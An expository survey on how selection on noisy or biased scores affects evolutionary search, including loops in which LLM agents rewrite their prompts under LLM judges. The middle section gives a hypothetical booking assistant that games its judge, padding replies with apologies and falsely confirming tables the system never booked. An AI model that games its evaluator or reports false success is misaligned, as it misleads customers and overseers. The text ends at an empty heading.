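# Selection on noisy scores in evolutionary search, and whether self-improving agents overfit their LLM judges

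## Search by scored selection, and agents that score themselves

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. It makes altered copies of a set of candidate solutions, scores the copies and carries the best into the next round. Engineers have used these algorithms since the 1960s for problems such as industrial design, scheduling and robot movement. In the 2020s researchers began applying them to AI agents, using a large language model (LLM) to write the altered copies and, in some systems, to score them.

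Every score in such a search is a measurement and can be wrong. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will therefore keep some that scored well by luck and some that scored well because the scorer misjudged them. This doesn't necessarily harm the search, since an overrated candidate may still be better than the one it replaces.

### One generation

Suppose an engineer wants a wing with little drag. Each candidate is a list of numbers that describes the wing's shape. The algorithm starts with a few candidates, often random ones, and creates more by making small random changes to one candidate (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). A simulation of the airflow then gives each new shape a score, called its fitness. The algorithm keeps only the fittest shapes and repeats the process with them. Each round is called a generation.

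The changes are blind, so only the fitness score directs the search. Fitness is a stand-in for what the engineer cares about, which is true quality: how well a candidate would do on average over all the cases that matter, measured without error. For the wing, those cases are every speed and angle at which it will fly, and the simulation covers only a few of them, approximately.

### The same cycle with a language model

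*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM agent into a foundation model and a scaffold. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The scaffold is everything around the model: instructions, memory, tools and control logic. Changing the weights takes further training, while changing the scaffold can be as simple as editing text. The loops discussed here keep the weights fixed and evolve the scaffold's text.

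For example, a restaurant's booking assistant might work from a page of written strategy that includes an instruction to ask for the date, time and number of guests, and then book. A second LLM reads the transcripts of conversations that went wrong. In several, the customer changed the date halfway through and the assistant booked the old one, so the second LLM adds an instruction to read the whole booking back after any change, before confirming it. The assistant then works through the same 40 test conversations with each version of the page. It makes the right booking in 26 of them with the old page and 29 with the new one, so the loop keeps the new page and begins the next generation from it.

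The incumbent is the page the loop currently keeps. The selection set is the cases on which the loop scores candidates to choose among them, here the 40 conversations. The acceptance rule in this example is to replace the incumbent if the new score is higher, but other rules are possible.

Published systems follow the same outline but add steps. *GEPA* (2025) introduced GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a method that evolves prompts, the instructions an LLM receives. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes one step of it. GEPA picks a parent prompt at random from a pool, with better odds for prompts that have the top score, or tie for it, on many individual cases. The agent runs with that parent on a small batch of feedback cases. A reflection model reads the outputs, the scores and the record of each run, then rewrites one part of the prompt. The agent runs with this child prompt on the same batch, and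 the child goes on to the full selection set only if its average score is higher than the parent's. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tests SkillOpt alongside GEPA. SkillOpt edits a single skill document, a file of instructions for one kind of task. It adds, deletes or replaces a few passages at a time and accepts an edit only if the selection score beats the best so far. The method in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) has a looser rule for exploring than for keeping rewrites. A rewrite becomes the working version if the score does not fall, but it replaces the stored best version only if the score rises.

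Failed runs seem to be the useful part of the feedback. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) covers 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In 11 of them, a revised skill beat the original on validation scores, and the winning revision was always written from feedback that included failed runs, never from successes alone.

Without selection, an LLM's rewrites can make a document worse, even though they are not blind in the way that random mutations are. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite expert-written skills for thirty rounds, with an instruction to find problems and improve the text but with no task, score or feedback. On a benchmark of 87 tasks, the agents' pass rate fell by 7.1 points on average after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. The models had kept the advice they would have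 written anyway and dropped much of what only the expert knew. The rewrites preserved 84% of the items that a model always produced when it wrote the skill from scratch, but only 23% of the items it never produced. These skills started out good and had a lot to lose, and a one-line starting prompt would have less. Still, where unselected rewriting makes a document worse, selecting on a score that does not distinguish better versions from worse ones will not prevent the decline.

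### Judges and critics

A program can check the booking assistant's main job, because the entry in the restaurant's system is either right or wrong. Programs can also check mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. But no program can look up whether an explanation was clear or a refusal tactful, and much of an assistant's work is like this. For such work, developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads an output, usually with a written rubric, and returns a score or picks the better of two outputs. Ren and colleagues describe one system, DEEVO, that has LLMs debate the merits of rival prompts and uses each prompt's win rate as its fitness.

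A critic is an LLM that comments on what went wrong in a conversation and what the strategy should have included. In peer critique, one LLM agent comments on another agent's output, and the comments serve as feedback on the strategy behind that output. The dialogue system DarwinTOD relies on peer critique.

A sound acceptance rule can still reject a bad proposal caused by an LLM critic's mistake, but it offers no such protection when the LLM is the judge, because the judge's mistakes are part of the rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, kept the two roles apart in their loop. An LLM grades each run from 0 to 10 to help diagnose what happened, while benchmark scores decide which agents survive, and a new agent that only ties with its parent is accepted if it costs less to run. A loop without an answer key lacks this separate check, so the same model, with the same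 blind spots, may both propose a change and approve it.

### How a score goes wrong

It helps to write the score that a candidate receives as a sum:

score = true quality + judge bias + noise

Noise is random error that averages out over many independent scores of the same candidate. Judge bias is error that a judge repeats each time it scores that candidate, so averaging does not remove it. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) draws this distinction. It notes that averaging n independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, and contrasts this with the error of approximate models in engineering. A simulation of airflow can take more than ten hours, so engineers often replace it with a faster approximate model. That model makes the same error every time, and only the true fitness function can correct it. An LLM judge is much like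 the approximate model, because it substitutes for a verdict that would be impractical to obtain for every candidate.

The first source of noise is the choice of cases. If the booking assistant's true success rate is 65%, its score on 40 randomly chosen conversations has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, which is as large as the new page's gain of three successes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a similar example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which one model gets 50 right and another 52. The standard deviation of such a score is 5 questions, so the second model is not reliably better, even if both would give identical answers on every rerun. Rerunning the same cases doesn't reduce this error, but adding fresh ones averages it out. A loop that uses one selection set for twenty generations is therefore subject to the same accidents of sampling in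 all twenty.

Noise also arises because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues ran each of their agents eight times on the same tasks from a banking and a coding benchmark, and a single agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.8 points between runs. Their own loop decides whether to accept a banking agent on 20 tasks, run once each, so a single task moves the score by 5 points. With this much noise, selection can be expected to pick badly sometimes. Across the four existing methods they tested, 5 of the 16 final winners had a lower average success rate over the eight runs than the agent the search had started from. One winner gained 5.2 points overall and solved 13 tasks that the starting agent had never solved in eight tries, but it failed every time on 10 that the starting agent had solved.

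LLM judges add randomness of their own. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge's verdicts were 86% consistent across repeated trials at a setting that allows random variation in its output, while different judges agreed with one another on 76% of items. The gap suggests bias, because the judges disagreed with one another more than a single judge disagreed with itself. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, separates randomness from bias more directly. Scores varied two to four times more between three judges than between ten runs of the same judge on the same outputs.

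*CyclicJudge* (2026) names some of these biases: position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears in a pair), length bias and self-preference. A judge can give the same verdict in every rerun and still be useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks the first answer.

A judge's errors affect selection only when they differ between candidates. If a judge adds half a point to every candidate's score, the ranking stays the same. The most dangerous errors are those a rewrite can exploit. For example, a rewritten strategy can easily make its answers longer, which raises its score if the judge favours length. Bias towards one position in a pair is less dangerous because a strategy doesn't control where its answers appear, and randomising the order deals with it.

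### Three outcomes of a rising score

When an agent's score goes up in a loop, the agent's quality may have risen by less than the score, stayed the same, or fallen.

Telling the three outcomes apart requires measuring quality afterwards on a held-out set of cases that the loop never uses for selection. Giummarra and colleagues had such a set and found all three outcomes.

| What happened | Run | Gain on the selection set | Gain on the held-out set |
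|---|---|---|---|
| Both rose, the score by more | GEPA, mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Score rose, quality stood still | SkillOpt, mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Flash | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Score rose, quality fell | SkillOpt, questions on several texts, Qwen3.8-27B | +15.6 | −3.2 |

The gains are in points out of 100, on a measure that differs between rows but is the same within each row. The selection scores alone do not distinguish the two mathematics runs. SkillOpt's gain in mathematics was three more correct answers out of 50 during selection, but only one more out of 250 on the held-out problems. In the last row, the selection gain that reversed on the held-out questions seems to be due more to a low starting score than to a lucky score for the edited skill. The edited skill scored about the same on both sets, 0.776 on selection and 0.789 on held-out questions, but the starting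 skill scored only 0.620 on the selection set, while the plain prompt scored 0.822 on the held-out questions.

Giummarra and colleagues scored every answer by comparing it with a known one, without an LLM judge, so these failures can occur even with a correct answer key. An LLM judge can cause them in another way. Suppose the booking assistant's judge gives higher marks to longer and warmer transcripts. Reading the booking back prevents some errors but also lengthens the transcript, so the score rises by more than the service improves. A later rewrite adds an apology to every reply, which raises the score without improving the bookings. Another has the assistant tell the customer that a table is confirmed before the restaurant's system has accepted the booking. The judge sees only the transcript, so it marks the booking as a success, and the customer arrives to find no table.

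An agent overfits its judge when it raises its score by fitting the judge's errors, without a matching gain in true quality. The apologies and the false confirmations are both examples of this, whether true quality stays the same or falls. The read-back rule is not an example, although its score is too high.

A held-out set marked by the same judge would not reveal any of this, because the apologies raise scores on new conversations as reliably as on old ones. Using new cases corrects for luck in the sample but not for the judge's bias. An independent measure of quality has to come from outside the judge, for instance from the restaurant's records or from people who read the transcripts. Ren and colleagues warn that a system will probably over-optimise to its evaluator's biases if the same evaluator is used both to drive the updates and to report the results. They recommend at least using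 a different judge or rubric for the final report and checking against cases that have verifiable answers. Their warning is an argument about incentives, and experiments are needed to establish how often this over-optimisation happens.

Two questions are therefore open. The first is when selection on flawed scores harms a search. Jin and Branke cite studies in which moderate noise helped the search escape a mediocre solution, and the winner's curse (the tendency of the best-scoring of several candidates to have a score above its true quality) can inflate the reported score even when the search chose the right candidate. The second is whether an LLM critic makes matters worse, given that its errors repeat and that the model rewriting the strategy can read them.

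## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually overrated

Suppose the loop in the restaurant example writes 16 versions of the booking assistant's page at once and tests each on its own random sample of about 140 conversations. The versions' true success rates average 65%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The version with the top score is probably better than average, but it has almost certainly been lucky too, so its score is higher than its true success rate. The size of the overestimate depends on the number of candidates, the spread of their true quality and the spread of the noise.

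### How much of the lead is real

The standard deviation of true quality is s, and that of the noise is e. We assume for now that both are normally distributed, that each candidate's noise is independent of its quality and of the other candidates' noise, and that the judge has no bias. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), which is about 4.47 points when s = 2 and e = 4.

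The highest of K random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ_K standard deviations above the mean. The value of κ_K is 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The winner's average lead over the mean is therefore

measured lead = κ_K · √(s² + e²)

which comes to 1.77 × 4.47, or about 7.9 points, for the 16 versions.

To see how much of this lead is quality, imagine scoring millions of versions in the same way and setting aside every one that scored 7.9 points above the mean. A version could get there by being 7.9 points better than average, but that is almost four standard deviations of quality, and such versions hardly exist. Luck of 7.9 points is only two standard deviations of noise, which is far more common. The typical member of the group is slightly better than average and very lucky. For normal distributions, the group's average lead in quality is a fixed fraction of its lead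 in score:

reliability = s² / (s² + e²)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Here it is 4/20, or 20%, so the group is about 1.6 points better than average and the other 6.3 points of its lead are luck. The same split applies to the winner among the 16. The loop looked only at scores, so for anyone who already knows a candidate's score, the fact that it won adds no information about its quality. Multiplying the measured lead by the reliability gives

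real lead = κ_K · s² / √(s² + e²)

Hu and Tang (2026) derive this result in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for loops in which an LLM rewrites its own instructions. The result is an average over many repetitions. In about one repetition out of five, the winner among the 16 is worse than the average version.

The table shows how the two leads, in points, change with the number of candidates or the noise when s stays at 2.

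| Candidates | Noise (e) | Measured lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Adding candidates raises the real and lucky parts of the lead in the same proportion. Testing each version on four times as many conversations halves the noise, so the loop picks better candidates. The real lead rises from 1.6 to 2.5 points, while the measured lead falls from 7.9 to 5.0 because luck adds less to it.

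Models of this kind can predict how fast a whole search converges. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (Miller and Goldberg, 1995) models algorithms that repeatedly hold a tournament, in which they draw a few candidates at random and keep the best-scoring one. On a simple test problem, maximizing the number of ones in a string of bits, the model's predictions were accurate over a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels.

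The formula is less accurate when quality is far from normally distributed. Hu and Tang found that it overstates reliability when a few rewrites are disastrous. This is probably because those rewrites increase the spread of quality without making it easier to choose among the other candidates.

### The same statistics under other names

Decision analysts rank projects or investments by estimated value and choose the top one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that these analysts should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate favours those that are too high. In the paper's simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it due to noise, since the reliability is zero.

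The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. In their 2007 correction to the article, Smith and Winkler reported a disappointment of 0.54 when the gap between true values is 1, and 0.07 when the gap is 3. The chance of picking the best alternative rises from 73% to 98% as the gap grows from 1 to 3. Smith and Winkler, who named the effect, had originally reported 0.22 for a gap of 1 because of an error in the simulation.

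Animal breeders have used the same arithmetic since the 1930s, in the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd average, h² (heritability) is the share of that advantage they pass on, and R is how far their offspring exceed the old average. If a farmer breeds from cattle that yield 1,000 litres more milk than average and the heritability is 0.3, the daughters should yield 300 litres more than average. The parents' other 700 litres came from causes they don't pass on, such as good feed. In a search, S corresponds to the measured lead, h² to the reliability of the scores, and R to the real lead.

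AI safety researchers call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Selecting on a measure that equals the goal plus an error also selects for the error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes this variant from others, including extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes candidates into a region where the usual relation between the measure and the goal breaks down. The derivation above covers only the regressional kind, since it assumes that the noise behaves the same way at every level of quality.

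### Why the winner can still be the best choice

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the mean:

estimated quality = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

Shrinkage reduces the lead of the winner of the 16 from 7.9 points to 1.6. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as disciplined scepticism.

When every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage reduces every lead by the same fraction without changing the ranking. The top scorer still has the highest expected quality, so a loop that has to pick one of the 16 versions can do no better with the information it has. The noise still reduces the loop's gain from the 3.5 points it would have made with perfect scores to 1.6, and correcting the winner's score afterwards recovers none of that loss.

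The correction matters when someone uses the score for anything besides ranking the 16. The winner's score would average 72.9%, while its true success rate would average 66.6%. If the restaurant could instead buy an assistant that has succeeded in 69% of many thousands of conversations, relying on the raw score would lead it to choose the wrong one. The same mistake could lead it to pay for a change that isn't worth the money or to stop searching too early.

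Shrinkage requires values for s and e. The number of test cases gives an estimate of e, and subtracting e² from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of s². Hierarchical Bayesian analysis formalises this idea by learning the spread of true values from the whole group of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) points out that Smith and Winkler's paper and a 2007 paper by Gelman both use this method. With only a few candidates, the estimate of s is rough.

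### When some scores are noisier than others

The ranking becomes unreliable when some candidates have been tested less than others. For example, if 16 versions have identical quality but eight of them are tested on four times as many conversations as the rest, the noise might be 2 points for those eight and 4 for the others. The best of the less-tested eight will then score 5.7 points above the mean on average, and the best of the well-tested eight only 2.8. Less-tested candidates win too often because their scores vary more.

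Each score then needs its own amount of shrinkage. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski (2008), in *On Selecting the Best Individual in Noisy Environments*, give the formula for a candidate that has had n tests, where e is the noise of a single test:

estimated quality = (mean × e²/s² + n × average score) / (e²/s² + n)

The prior mean has the same weight as e²/s² extra tests, which is four in the running example. A version that leads by 8 points after one test has an estimated lead of 8/(1 + 4), or 1.6 points. A version that leads by an average of 3 points over twelve tests has an estimated lead of (12 × 3)/(12 + 4), or 2.25 points, so it is the better choice.

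It may be better to test some candidates more than others. Jaśkowski and Kotłowski simulated choosing a final winner with a fixed budget of 8,192 tests. Dividing the tests equally among the candidates performed poorly even with moderate noise. Repeatedly retesting the leader or its closest challenger was nearly optimal in most of the situations they examined, and it didn't require the values of s or e.

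More testing does not remove the problem if the candidates differ in how variable their results are. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, 2011) proved that the rule for selecting survivors then determines what kind of candidate a search converges on. Their model has an infinite population, no mutation and a fresh random score for every individual in each generation. If the algorithm keeps the top 10% of scores, the population converges on the candidate with the highest 90th percentile, even if another has a higher average. If candidates instead reproduce in proportion to their scores, the population converges on the one with the highest average.

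They illustrated this with a dice game in which a player adds up rolls and may stop at any time, but loses everything on rolling a 4. In a simulated population of 100, three strategies competed, stopping at 10, 16 or 22 points. Keeping the top 10% consistently favoured stopping at 22, the riskiest strategy, while keeping the top half favoured 10, the most cautious. Reproduction in proportion to score mostly favoured 16, which has the highest average score. Harsh selection on single runs may therefore reward agents for performing erratically.

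### Comparing the winner with the incumbent

A loop normally compares the winner with the incumbent, whose score is also noisy. If the incumbent scored 3 points too low, every candidate appears to gain 3 points more than it really does. The ranking of the candidates stays the same, but the loop may accept one that is no improvement.

Hu and Tang therefore split the noise in a measured gain into an error shared by all the candidates and an error specific to each. Only the specific error belongs in the formula for reliability. If half of the noise variance in the running example were shared by all 16 versions, the reliability would be 33% instead of 20%, and the real lead would be 2.0 points instead of 1.6. In their experiments, about half of the noise variance was shared, because the candidates were all rewrites of one text and were compared with the same incumbent on the same cases. The shared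 error averages zero on fresh cases. It may not average zero on a reused selection set, because the incumbent was selected on those same cases and its score on them is probably too high.

Acceptance creates a further bias when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers the success rate by 4 points, and the noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points. The measurement error averages zero over all such rewrites, but a loop that keeps whatever scores better accepts one only if the error exceeds +4 points, which happens 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the error in those cases averages 1.53 standard deviations, or 6.1 points. The loop therefore records an average gain of about 2 points for rewrites that lower the success rate by 4.

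Proposing more rewrites per generation makes the overrating worse if all of them are equally harmful. Suppose every rewrite lowers quality by 2 points, the incumbent's quality is known exactly and each new score has fresh noise of 4 points. A loop that tries one rewrite per generation accepts it 31% of the time and loses 0.6 points per generation on average. A loop that tries 16 almost always finds one that scores above the incumbent, so it loses nearly 2 points per generation while its scores show a gain of about 5. Hu and Tang prove more generally that the decline per generation equals the harm done by a rewrite multiplied by the chance of accepting one. Their result assumes that no rewrite ever helps and that rewrites stay equally harmful as the agent declines, so it describes a worst case more than a typical loop.

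Shrinkage again provides the correction, but this time towards the average effect of a rewrite. If rewrites change quality by μ on average, a loop with independent noise should accept the best one only when

measured gain > −μ · e²/s²

With μ = −2, s = 2 and e = 4, the threshold is 8 points. Accepting any positive gain is the best rule only if rewrites are neutral on average. The formula maximises the expected improvement from one generation, and applying it requires knowing μ, s and e in advance.

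### When the largest errors dominate

With normal noise, more selection always brings some real gain, but other kinds of error break this rule. Suppose scoring is perfect except for a fault that gives one version in a hundred a bonus of 50 points, regardless of its quality. With s = 2, choosing the best of 16 versions gives a real lead of about 3.0 points, because usually none of them has the bonus. Choosing the best of 100 gives only about 2.2, because usually at least one version has the bonus, and often only one does, so it wins regardless of its quality. With 1,000 versions the gain recovers, because about ten have the bonus and the best of those wins.

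There is no such recovery if larger and larger errors keep turning up as the search continues. This is possible with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high score is then most likely the result of one enormous error. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) set out the idea in plain words, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved it. They model selection as keeping only candidates whose score, quality plus error, exceeds a threshold t. Their theorem has four assumptions:

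- Quality and error are independent.
- Quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. The chance that quality exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error does, must shrink faster than 1/t^p for some p greater than 1.

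Under these assumptions, as t rises, the average quality of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates, so extreme selection neither improves nor worsens average quality. The word "catastrophic" alludes to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses a skill entirely without becoming much worse than random, as the *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* discussion explains.

A companion theorem covers errors whose tails fall off faster than any exponential, such as normally distributed errors. If the error is independent of quality, and quality has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the average quality of the selected candidates grows without limit as t rises.

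El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how average quality changes as selection becomes stricter. In one of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. Average quality first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to what it would be without selection, so a moderately strict search would do better than a very strict one. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, however, even the strictest selection works well, because the highest scores then come from outstanding candidates.

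All these results assume that the error is independent of quality. Without that assumption selection can do active harm, even when the errors are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for this case. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the real fraction of a high score's lead is

(s² + c) / (s² + e² + 2c)

With c = 0 this fraction is the reliability. The fraction stays positive whenever quality varies more than the error, which is the condition Majka and El-Mhamdi state. In the running example the error varies more, so the fraction turns negative if the correlation between quality and error falls below −0.5, and the top scorers would then be worse than average. An LLM judge could produce such a correlation by repeatedly favouring a habit that is more common in weak strategies.

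Selection can do even more harm when the error is heavy-tailed and also depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. The highest scores then come from the worst candidates, and stricter selection lowers quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues give a milder example, in which the noise is normal and affects only candidates within one standard deviation of average quality. As selection gets stricter, the quality of the selected candidates approaches but can't exceed one standard deviation above average, the top of the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that quality returns to the average.

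A success rate on a fixed number of conversations can't, strictly speaking, have heavy-tailed noise, because it lies between 0 and 100%. The danger is greater for scores without a ceiling, such as the profits of a trading agent. Kwa and colleagues also examined a small and a medium-sized reward model, both trained to predict how people would rate a text. The models' scores looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors were too. Other researchers had nevertheless found that optimising against such models for too long reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because people may also dislike the texts that exploit a reward model's mistakes.

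## When noisy scores slow or stall evolutionary search

The formulas so far describe a single round of selection, but a search runs for hundreds or thousands. Noise that is harmless early on can do serious damage later, because the candidates become more alike as the search improves. A lucky score can also persist into later generations if the search keeps a parent along with its old score. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied both problems, mostly on test functions simple enough to analyse exactly.

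### How noise slows progress

The standard test function for continuous search is the sphere. A candidate is a list of n numbers, and its score is R², where R is its distance from the best point, so lower scores are better here. Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that mutate such a list by adding a small, normally distributed random number to each entry. In the simplest, the (1+1)-ES, one parent produces one offspring per generation, and whichever scores better becomes the next parent.

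Suppose the added numbers have a standard deviation of σ. Arnold and Beyer, in *Local Performance of the (1+1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, show that when n is very large, an offspring improves on its parent's true score by

improvement = 2R·z − n·σ²

where z is how far the step goes towards the optimum, which is negative half the time. The term n·σ² is a loss that comes with every step. In many dimensions nearly all of a random step is sideways, and a sideways step increases the distance from the centre. The average mutation is therefore harmful, and the search depends on selection to find the exceptions.

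With n = 100 and σ at 1.2% of the remaining distance, which is about the best step size without noise, a mutation worsens the score by 1.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4%. With exact scores, R² shrinks by 0.40% per generation. If every measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the score, Arnold and Beyer's formula gives a reduction of 0.29%. At 2% noise the reduction is 0.07%, and at 2.8% the search moves away from the optimum. These figures assume that the algorithm rescores the parent in every generation. They are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions.

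### Why the search stalls

In many applications the noise keeps the same standard deviation e throughout the search, while the differences between candidates shrink. On the sphere, the quantity that matters is

relative noise = e·n / (2R²)

In the example, noise of 2% of the score is a relative noise of 1. Each time the search halves its distance from the optimum, the relative noise quadruples. Progress stops when it reaches some critical value c, which is about 1.2 in the example, so the search stalls at a distance of

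R = √(e·n / 2c)

If the search gets closer to the optimum than this by luck, it tends to drift away again. Beyer (2000), in *Evolutionary algorithms in noisy environments*, identified slower convergence and this residual distance as the two main effects of noise, and observed both effects in genetic algorithms and evolution strategies.

Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, ran two evolution strategies 100 times each on a ten-dimensional sphere, with noise levels from 0.0001 to 1 and a budget of 10,000 evaluations. At first the strategies progressed equally fast at every noise level. Then each run stalled, and the noisier runs stalled sooner and farther from the optimum. The strategies normally reduce their mutation step size as they approach the optimum, but with noise it stopped shrinking and fluctuated. Kruisselbrink expects similar stalls on many other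 problems, because most smooth functions resemble the sphere's quadratic shape near an optimum.

### More repeats or a larger population

The obvious remedy is to score each candidate several times and average the results. Halving the noise this way requires four times as many evaluations. The stall distance depends on the square root of the noise, so halving that distance requires sixteen times as many.

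Arnold and Beyer calculated when scoring offspring more than once makes a (1+1)-ES more efficient, assuming it keeps its parent's old score and always uses the best step size. Scoring each offspring once is most efficient up to a relative noise of 1.44. Two scores are best up to 1.90, three up to 2.26, and ten between 3.75 and 3.94. The best number of repeats grows roughly with the square of the noise. A search that repeats every measurement from the start therefore wastes most of its early evaluations.

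The alternative is to spend the extra evaluations on a larger population, with more parents and more offspring in the same proportion. Kruisselbrink cites two formulas for how the stall distance then depends on p, the number of parents:

- If each offspring descends from one parent, the distance is at least proportional to √(e·n / √p).
- If every offspring starts from the average of all the parents, it is approximately proportional to √(e·n / p).

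Using sixteen times as many evaluations to score candidates repeatedly halves the stall distance. Making the population sixteen times larger also halves it according to the formula for single parents, but cuts it to a quarter if the strategy averages its parents. Averaging helps because it partly cancels the parents' random sideways movements, including those that survived selection because of noise. Arnold and Beyer likewise note in *Local Performance of the (μ/μI, λ)-ES in a Noisy Environment* that strategies with several parents often outperform single-parent ones when scores are noisy.

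In 1994 Hammel and Bäck concluded from experiments that scoring each candidate repeatedly was better than enlarging the population. In 2003 Beyer and colleagues concluded the opposite for a strategy that averages its parents. Kruisselbrink compared the two approaches at an equal budget of 10,000 evaluations. For a strategy that combines parents in pairs, scoring 35 offspring five or ten times each worked better than having five or ten times as many offspring. For CMA-ES, a widely used strategy that takes a weighted average of its parents, the larger population worked better. Kruisselbrink thinks this difference between algorithms can explain why the earlier conclusions conflicted.

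Both remedies slow the search while it is still far from the optimum, so it makes sense to start with few evaluations and add more later. Deciding when to add them is difficult. One method keeps re-scoring two candidates until a statistical test finds a significant difference between them. In a comparison that Kruisselbrink describes, even the best versions of this method did worse than scoring every candidate 50 times, a number tuned for that problem. The test needs very many scores when two candidates are almost equal, which is when the choice between them matters least.

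Another remedy, which needs no extra evaluations, is to test large mutations, whose effects stand out from the noise, and then move only a small part of the way toward the best one. In theory, this works well on the sphere function, but Kruisselbrink reports that it fails there in practice because the strategy adapts its step size wrongly.

### The lucky parent

A programmer who doesn't expect noise has no reason to score a candidate twice, so the (1+1)-ES compares every offspring with the score its parent received at birth. Parents with lucky scores survive longer, so the current parent is usually overrated. In the example with 2% noise, the overestimate settles at about 4.2% of the score, or twice the standard deviation of the noise. Only about 6% of offspring then replace their parent, compared with 34% if the algorithm re-scores the parent each time. Loops that rewrite an LLM agent's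 strategy can also get stuck on a strategy that got a lucky score, as the next section shows.

Arnold and Beyer found that keeping the parent's old score, although it can overrate the parent, gives at least as much progress per generation as re-scoring, provided each version uses its best step size. It also needs only one evaluation per generation instead of two. The table uses their formulas to compare the options in the 100-dimensional example with the step size fixed. It shows the percentage by which R² shrinks per generation.

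| Noise (% of score) | Parent re-scored | Old score kept | Parent re-scored, best margin required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2.8 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Keeping the parent's old score helps because most mutations are harmful, so an offspring that appears slightly better than its parent is probably worse. An overrated parent blocks such offspring, but it also blocks many real improvements, and here the overestimate is about twice as large as it should be. Arnold and Beyer therefore suggest that re-scoring the parent occasionally may be better than re-scoring it every time or never.

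Threshold selection blocks false improvements more directly. It re-scores the parent and accepts an offspring only if it beats the parent's score by a minimum margin. The acceptance formula from the previous section gives the best margin. At 2% noise, the average mutation lowers the score by 1.5 points (percent of the score), and the variance of its effect is about 6. The measured gain includes noise from both scores, with a combined variance of 8. The margin should therefore be 1.5 × 8/6, or 2 points, which is also the overestimate Arnold and Beyer find ideal.

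In the original units of the score, this margin equals n·e²/(2R²), so it must grow as the search gets closer to the optimum. Markon and colleagues, who proposed threshold selection for evolution strategies in 2001, showed that with a suitable margin the (1+1)-ES can get arbitrarily close to the optimum of the sphere despite constant noise, though progress becomes ever slower. Kruisselbrink points out that setting the margin is difficult in practice because it requires good estimates of both the noise and the remaining distance in score.

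Keeping old scores can also disrupt step-size control. Many evolution strategies follow the one-fifth rule, which enlarges mutations when more than a fifth of offspring succeed and shrinks them when fewer do. The rule assumes that smaller steps succeed more often. But when a parent's score is too high by chance, small steps fail because they can't produce an improvement large enough to beat that score, and the rule then makes the steps even smaller.

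Arnold and Beyer calculate that above a relative noise of about 0.47, no step size achieves a success rate of one fifth. They tested the one-fifth rule in 40 dimensions for 2,000 generations, and it worked reasonably well at a relative noise of 0.4. At 0.8, the step size shrank towards zero, and the strategy made only two real improvements after generation 500. The search could have continued with larger steps.

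### The disagreement over re-scoring

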